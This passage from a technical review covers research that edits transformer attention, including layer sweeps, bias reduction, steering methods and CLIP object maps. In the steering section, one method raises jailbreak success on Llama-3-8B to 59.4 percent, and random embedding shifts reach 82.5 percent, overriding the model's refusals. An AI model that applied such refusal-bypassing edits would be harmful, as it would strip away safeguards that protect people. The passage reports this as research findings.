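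| Layers edited | Average accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 65.6 |
| 24 to 31, the top eight | 60.4 |
| 23 to 30 | 58.6 |
| Eight layers between 12 and 26 | 39.8 |
| The bottom eight | 32.7 |

The late edits clearly did less harm than the early ones. But when the model had to write out its answers, the same edit to the top eight layers cut accuracy from 70.6 to 12.4 percent on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and from 49.7 to 1.3 percent on GSM8K.

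This collapse is evidence against Liu and Liu's explanation. When each token attends only to itself, its attention weights still sum to one. If the value vectors in a text's late layers were alike, each token's own value vector would be nearly the same as the usual average, so the edit should barely matter on any task.

Multiplying each token's own value contribution by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen separately for each layer to minimise prediction error on encyclopedia text, repaired much of the damage. The best factor was 0.2 or less in seven of the eight layers, and zero in three. With these factors, accuracy recovered to 61.5 percent on TriviaQA and 36.2 percent on GSM8K. Switching late attention almost off therefore worked much better than making each token attend to itself. If the tokens' value vectors were alike, making each token attend to itself would work better, because it would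 keep the part the vectors share, which switching a head off removes.

Attention sinks could explain this. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* proves that, under conditions it finds in trained decoders, a head adds nothing to a token if and only if that token attends only to the sink. If many late heads normally add almost nothing in this way, forcing each token to attend to itself would make them add a full value vector instead. In such heads, the sink's value vector would differ greatly from the others, and a late edit that shifts attention away from the sink could be very harmful.

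### Removing image tokens from a decoder

Some decoders also accept pictures, which an image encoder first converts into tokens. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied one such model, LLaVA-NeXT 7B. They set the embeddings of all image tokens to zero, one layer at a time, and had the model describe the picture. A second language model then rated the description's coherence. The edit severely reduced coherence in early layers but hardly affected it after layer 12.

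Rajaram and colleagues conclude that the image information has moved into the text tokens by then. Coherence alone is weak evidence for this, because a fluent description of the wrong picture would also score well. Better evidence comes from a related experiment in which they pushed the image tokens towards a different kind of object. The later they did this, the less it changed what the model described.

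Linear classifiers could still identify the main object in a picture from the average of the picture's image tokens at layers throughout the model. The information remained easy to extract from those positions, but later layers had mostly stopped using it.

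## Attention editing in use: steering text models, reducing bias and reading images

The experiments above changed attention to find out what it does. Other researchers change it for practical purposes, such as reducing stereotypes, making a chat model follow its instructions or finding the objects in a picture. They often edit every layer, or choose a few without reporting how the others compare, so we may learn little about which layers produced a good result.

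### Retraining encoders to reduce bias

Gaci and colleagues looked for stereotypes in BERT's attention by appending words for social groups to ordinary sentences. For example, they added "he" and "she" after "The doctor asked the nurse a question". In one head "doctor" attended far more to "he", and in another "nurse" attended to "she".

For each head, they listed the weights that the sentence's tokens gave to each group word and computed the correlation between the lists. They treated a low correlation as bias. This measure misses one kind of imbalance, because if every token gives "he" twice the weight of "she", the correlation is still 1.

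By this measure, the lower layers were more biased than the upper ones. Gaci and colleagues suggest this is because lower layers are closer to the input words. Similar embeddings in the upper layers could also contribute, because if "he" and "she" have become alike by then, they will tend to have similar keys and so receive similar attention.

Their training method minimises two terms, summed over all layers and heads:

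Loss = ‖A − A⁰‖² + 2 Σ_g ‖a_g − a₁‖²

A holds the attention weights among the sentence's own tokens, A⁰ holds the same weights in the original encoder, and a_g holds the weights that these tokens give to group word g. The first term preserves the encoder's original attention, and the second makes each group word receive the same attention as the first group word. In 80 percent of training steps, Gaci and colleagues appended random words instead of group words and trained the encoder to copy its original attention. Without these steps, the encoder might have learned to treat all the words of a second sentence alike.

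Equalising attention in all heads worked better than equalising it in fewer, down to 10. But this setting was chosen using the same correlation that the training directly improves, so the comparison gives little evidence about which heads affect the encoder's output.

The output became less biased. On CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model rates stereotypes as more likely than their opposites, the model preferred the stereotype 54.6 percent of the time, down from 60.5 percent, where 50 is ideal. In another test, the encoder had to classify "The driver owns a van" as neither implying nor contradicting "The man owns a van". For sentences about race, the share of correct answers rose from 77 to 93 percent. The result for gender is unclear, because the main text reports a rise from 36 to 67 percent but an appendix gives 0.4 percent for the same method.

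This training updates all of the encoder's parameters, including the value matrices and the feed-forward blocks, so we can't credit the improvement to the new attention weights alone. Pruthi and colleagues also showed that a retrained model can keep using words it no longer appears to attend to. A cleaner test would impose the equalised weights on the original encoder without changing its parameters.

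Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, avoid the need to name the groups at all. They started from a common failure of hate-speech classifiers, which may label "As a Muslim woman, I agree" as hateful because of two words. Their remedy is to make every token spread its attention more widely. They measure the spread by the entropy of a token's weights, averaged over heads:

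Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ

During fine-tuning, they average this over the tokens of a text, add up the results for all 12 layers, and subtract 0.01 times the sum from the loss. On artificial English sentences that mention women, the chance that the classifier ranked a hateful sentence above a harmless one rose from 71 to 80 percent. In Italian it rose only from 47 to 49 percent, still no better than guessing.

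It is unclear how much of the English gain comes from attention. The paper's formula passes the averaged weights through a second softmax before computing the entropy, which flattens them. In a 20-token text, the entropy is then 2.95 for a token that attends to only one token and 3.00 for one that attends equally to all. With 12 layers and a factor of 0.01, attention can then change the loss by at most 0.005, whereas guessing between two labels gives a loss of 0.69.

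Attanasio and colleagues also trained their model longer, for 20 epochs, but stopped training the ordinary BERT once it no longer improved. Ten runs took 22 hours with the entropy term and 7 without, although they note that the term itself adds little computing time. The longer training could explain part of the difference.

### Training the last layer to follow human highlights

Two other methods train only the attention of [CLS] in BERT's last layer, the one row there that a [CLS] classifier uses.

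For *HateXplain* (2020), Mathew, Saha and colleagues collected about 20,000 social media posts and asked people to highlight the words that made a post hateful or offensive. They then fine-tuned BERT to classify the posts and to match its last-layer [CLS] attention to the highlights. For harmless posts, the target was equal attention to every token.

Accuracy rose from 69.0 to 69.8 percent. The classifier also got better at telling toxic from harmless posts that mention the same community, with its score rising from 0.762 to 0.807. Strangely, its attention agreed less with the human highlights, and the F1 score for picking out the highlighted words fell from 0.497 to 0.411. The classifier apparently did not improve because [CLS] had learned to attend to the words people chose. The equal targets for harmless posts may have reduced the agreement with the highlights.

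Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, applied the idea to sentence inference. Their data included explanations of why, for example, "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" contradicts "A dog is sleeping in his bed". They gave equal target weights to the words in the explanation ("dog", "sleeping" and "swims") and zero to the rest. They then trained the model on the usual loss plus the squared difference between these targets and the attention from [CLS].

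They also ran a control in which they shuffled the targets within each sentence. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the first two columns are averages over 25 training runs. The third row covers a dataset the models never saw in training.

| Test | Ordinary BERT | Human targets | Shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| SNLI, hard examples | 79.4 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
| MNLI | 72.4 | 73.3 | 71.4 |

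The gains are small, but the control shows that they depend on which words the targets emphasise. Merely constraining the attention made BERT worse. Training three of the 12 heads worked better than training all of them, probably because the heads have different functions.

Stacey and colleagues report that the last layer was the best one to train. This may be because late attention matters, or because training a later layer adjusts more of the encoder. An attention weight in layer 12 depends on the parameters of every layer below it, so training it adjusts the whole encoder, while a weight in layer 3 depends only on the first three layers.

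The training also changed layer 11, which had no targets. There, the share of [CLS] attention going to the first sentence rose from 31 to 54 percent. Editing the last layer of a finished model would not affect the layers below it. Adding a new attention layer on top of BERT and training that one instead still gave most of the SNLI gain (90.1 percent), so the benefit does not depend on BERT's own last-layer heads.

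### Three rules for steering a language model

Methods that steer trained language models avoid this problem because they don't change the parameters. Most of them increase the attention from generated words to an instruction or another highlighted passage. Guardieiro and colleagues write three of these methods as changes to the attention scores. Let ψᵢ be the share of token i's attention that already goes to the passage in one head.

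- PASTA, by Zhang and colleagues: s′ᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ + log α for tokens outside the passage, in selected heads
- SpotLight: s′ᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ + log(ψ\* / ψᵢ) for tokens in the passage, in all heads where ψᵢ is below a target ψ\*
- INSTABOOST, their own method: s′ᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ + B for tokens in the passage, in all heads

All three edits add a constant to some of a token's scores, but they move very different amounts of attention. The table shows the share of attention the passage receives after each edit, with α = 0.01, a target of 20 percent, and a B that multiplies weights by 5.

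| Share before the edit | PASTA | SpotLight | INSTABOOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 84% | 17% | 21% |
| 30% | 98% | 30% | 68% |

SpotLight falls short of its target because the added weight also increases the softmax denominator. It brings all heads that attend little to the passage to about the same level of attention, even those that normally give it almost none. INSTABOOST barely affects those heads, which is why Guardieiro and colleagues see no need to select heads. In a head that already attends somewhat to the passage, PASTA removes nearly all attention from everything else, so the choice of heads matters much more.

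The comparison of methods used Llama-3-8B. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the intended behaviour, averaged over the tasks of each kind. In the jailbreaking tasks, the intended behaviour was complying with requests the model normally refuses.

| Task | Instruction alone | PASTA | SpotLight | INSTABOOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing an emotion | 69.3 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
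| Adopting an AI persona | 86.0 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 59.4 |
| Answering questions | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Avoiding toxic language | 64.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

Too much attention to the instruction can make a model neglect the question. When SpotLight's attention target was 40 percent and the instruction was to sound sad, the model responded to "How do you define art?" by describing its sadness and never mentioned art.

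Guardieiro and colleagues also tried jailbreaking with methods that shift the model's embeddings, and included a random shift as a baseline. The random shift succeeded in 82.5 percent of attempts, more than any deliberate method. Refusals may be easy to disrupt, in which case a successful jailbreak is poor evidence that the model is following the highlighted instruction.

INSTABOOST edits all layers at once, so these results can't separate early from late attention.

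### Editing keys instead of scores

Fast implementations of attention never store the full matrix of weights, so the weights are awkward to edit. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore edit the keys of the highlighted tokens before the model computes any attention scores. In one timing test, this added 0.03 seconds per text, compared with 1.03 seconds for PASTA.

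Their method, SEKA, first learns which directions in a head's keys reflect relevance. It compares the keys of a passage on its own with the keys of the same passage alongside a question it answers, and alongside an irrelevant one. A singular value decomposition of each comparison gives directions ranked by strength. The matrix P⁺ projects a key onto the strongest directions for the relevant question, and P⁻ onto the weakest for the irrelevant one. With g⁺ and g⁻ setting the strength, the edited key is:

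k′ = k + ½(g⁺P⁺k + g⁻P⁻k)

The attention score is the product of the query and the key, so amplifying part of a key adds a bias that differs from query to query. If a query points away from the amplified part, the bias is negative and lowers the token's score. This may be why a later key-editing method worked best with a negative strength on one combination of model and task.

SEKA edits only heads whose keys move far enough when the question changes from irrelevant to relevant. In the Qwen3 models, these heads are mostly in the middle and late layers, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the model retrieves information there. But a token's key can reflect the question only after attention has mixed the question into that token's embedding, and this has not yet happened in the first layer. The criterion would therefore favour later layers even if editing early ones worked just as well.

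The controls used random directions instead of the learned ones, first in the selected heads and then in all heads. In the task with new facts, the prompt gives an old and a new version of a fact and highlights the new one, which the model should use. The scores are percentages.

| Model and task | Unedited | SEKA | Random, selected heads | Random, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, new facts | 45.0 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 86.1 |
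| Qwen3-4B, occupations from biographies | 79.8 | 91.0 | 86.6 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, changing pronouns | 93.1 | 95.2 | 90.4 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, new facts | 37.6 | 98.9 | 86.3 | 95.3 |
| Gemma3-12B, new facts | 45.3 | 98.9 | 63.1 | 61.0 |

On new facts, random directions gave Qwen3-4B most of the improvement that SEKA's learned directions did. Much of SEKA's effect there evidently comes from enlarging the keys of the right tokens in almost any direction. The learned directions mattered far more for Gemma3-12B.

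Selecting heads usually helped, but not for Qwen3-14B on new facts. These controls remove head selection only when the directions are random, so they don't show whether selection matters for learned directions.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-Δ*, replace the selection with a weight for every head. They also learn directions from the difference between the relevant and irrelevant conditions, which removes whatever the two have in common. If D is the average distance that a head's keys move between the conditions, and δ a threshold, the head's weight and the edited key are:

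w = log(1 + e^(D − δ))

k′ = k + g w P k

These weights differ only slightly between heads, although Ge and colleagues describe them as letting weak heads contribute less. With their best threshold of 0.08, a head whose keys don't move gets a weight of 0.65, and one whose keys move by 0.3 gets 0.81. Average movements in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B are around 0.175, so the method edits most heads with nearly equal strength. It still reached 92.4 percent on the occupation task, against 90.9 for SEKA in the same comparison. Restricting the edit to certain heads or layers may be unnecessary when the directions are well chosen.

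A second version also edits the value vectors in the same way. In Qwen3-4B, the relevance signal was strongest in the middle layers for keys and in the late layers for values. In the late layers, the same token's value vectors therefore differ depending on the question, though this does not measure how far apart the tokens of a single text are. Editing values alone raised accuracy on the occupation task from 79.8 to 82.4 percent. Editing keys alone raised it to 92.4 percent, and editing both brought no further gain.

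### Steering only the late layers

The method in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) can work only if late attention edits have an effect. It edits attention only in a band of late decoder layers, in roughly a quarter of the heads, and only while the model writes its answer, not while it processes the prompt.

Their aim is to help models understand obfuscated code, which behaves like the original but has meaningless names, dead code or a tangled structure. A conventional program analysis finds the parts of the code that connect the input to the output and gives each token j a relevance pⱼ. The edit multiplies each attention weight by a power of this relevance and renormalises:

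a′ⱼ = aⱼ(pⱼ + ε)^β / Σₘ aₘ(pₘ + ε)^β

This is the same as adding β log(pⱼ + ε) to the score. On one benchmark of true-or-false questions about a program's output, obfuscation lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 76.5 to 64.0 percent. Steering raised it to 77.4 percent, while telling the model in the prompt to concentrate on the same tokens raised it only to 73.0 percent. Across four models and two benchmarks, steering raised first-attempt accuracy by 3 to 13 points. The results for two or three attempts mean less, because three random guesses at a true-or-false question include a correct one 87.5 percent of the time.

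Rong and colleagues also found that steered models wrote longer explanations, which suggests a limit on how far this result applies to encoders. When an edit in the late layers changes a decoder's next word, that word becomes part of the input and every layer processes it at the next step, so one changed word can redirect the whole answer. An encoder produces its output in a single pass, so a change in its last layers cannot affect the earlier ones.

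Tests on a 2026 driving model compare depths more directly. Biasing attention in the last eight layers moved the planned path by 16.7 cm on average, while the same kind of edit in the first eight moved it by 2.0 cm. This is the opposite of what the claim about late edits predicts. However, the averages cover only five cases, and equal biases need not move equal amounts of attention. As with INSTABOOST, a bias has little effect on heads that give the chosen tokens almost no attention. If the early heads gave those tokens less attention before the edit, the difference would reflect the heads' attention patterns more than their depth.

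### Suppressing a token to explain a prediction

AtMan, the method by which Deiseroth and colleagues explain predictions, scales down the attention scores of one token at a time. The token's influence is the resulting increase in the model's loss on the original answer:

influence of token i = loss with i suppressed − loss without an edit

Editing every layer suits this purpose. If AtMan suppressed "river" only in the upper layers, the other tokens would already contain information from that word, and "river" might seem irrelevant to an answer that depended on it. But because AtMan edits every layer, its score can't show at which depth the word mattered.

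In images, neighbouring patches often show parts of the same object, so suppressing one patch of a dog leaves many others that carry nearly the same information. AtMan therefore also suppresses tokens whose embeddings are similar to that of the chosen token, which removes something closer to the whole object. The method needs no gradients, which saves memory, but it requires a separate run for each token.

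### Finding objects with CLIP's last layer

Last-layer edits to an encoder have succeeded most clearly in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Its image encoder adds a class token, similar to [CLS], to the patches of a picture, and training compares only this token's final embedding with the caption. To find objects, researchers instead compare each patch's final embedding with the names of possible objects and label the patch with the best match.

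This works poorly with CLIP's own attention. In *SCLIP* (2023), Wang, Mei and Yuille report an average score of 14.1 percent on eight datasets. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes.

*Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* (2022) introduced a simple remedy, MaskCLIP, which discards the queries and keys of the last attention layer and gives each patch only its own value vector. SCLIP instead lets each patch attend to patches with similar queries or similar keys, so the patches of one object mostly exchange information with one another. This edit to the last layer raised the average to 38.2 percent without retraining, compared with 33.9 percent for the best earlier method.

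An edit could not make such a difference if all patches had nearly the same value vector. CLIP's training may explain why the value vectors are useful while the patches' original attention weights are not. In the last layer, the class token averages the patches' value vectors, so training had to make those vectors informative. But the training objective never used the patches' final embeddings, so training did not optimize where the patches attend in that layer.

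The effect of this late edit depends on the read-out. It would not change CLIP's ordinary output, which uses only the class token's row in the last layer.

*ClearCLIP* (2024) identifies the residual connection in the last layer as the main source of noise in the object maps and removes it, along with the feed-forward block. The final patch embeddings then come from attention alone, so the new attention weights affect them more. *ResCLIP* (2025) improves the last layer's attention pattern using patterns from intermediate layers, where patches of the same object attend to one another more.

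### Checks before trusting an edit

Before editing attention in a late layer, it helps to work out which attention rows can affect the read-out. In the last layer, only the [CLS] row can affect a [CLS] classifier, but every patch's row matters when CLIP labels patches.

The spread of the value vectors then indicates how large an effect the edit can have. If the weights still sum to one, each edited head's output changes by exactly Δ = t (v⁺ − v⁻). To check whether this will noticeably change the layer's output, one can pass Δ through the output matrix and compare the length of the result with that of the embedding on the residual connection. The calculation needs no labelled data.

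A sweep applies the edit to one layer or a small block of layers at a time. The edit's strength should vary so that it moves the same amount of attention each time, since a fixed bias would mix the effect of depth with the effect of how much attention the chosen tokens already received. After retraining, a sweep could copy the new attention weights into the original encoder one layer at a time, which would separate their effect from that of everything else the training changed.

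The last check is a random edit of equal size. It should use the same layers and heads, move the same amount of attention and favour the same number of tokens, but with the tokens chosen at random. For key editing, random directions are a useful second control. For training on human highlights, the control is to shuffle the targets. If the random edit works as well as the intended one, the gain did not come from attending to the right words.
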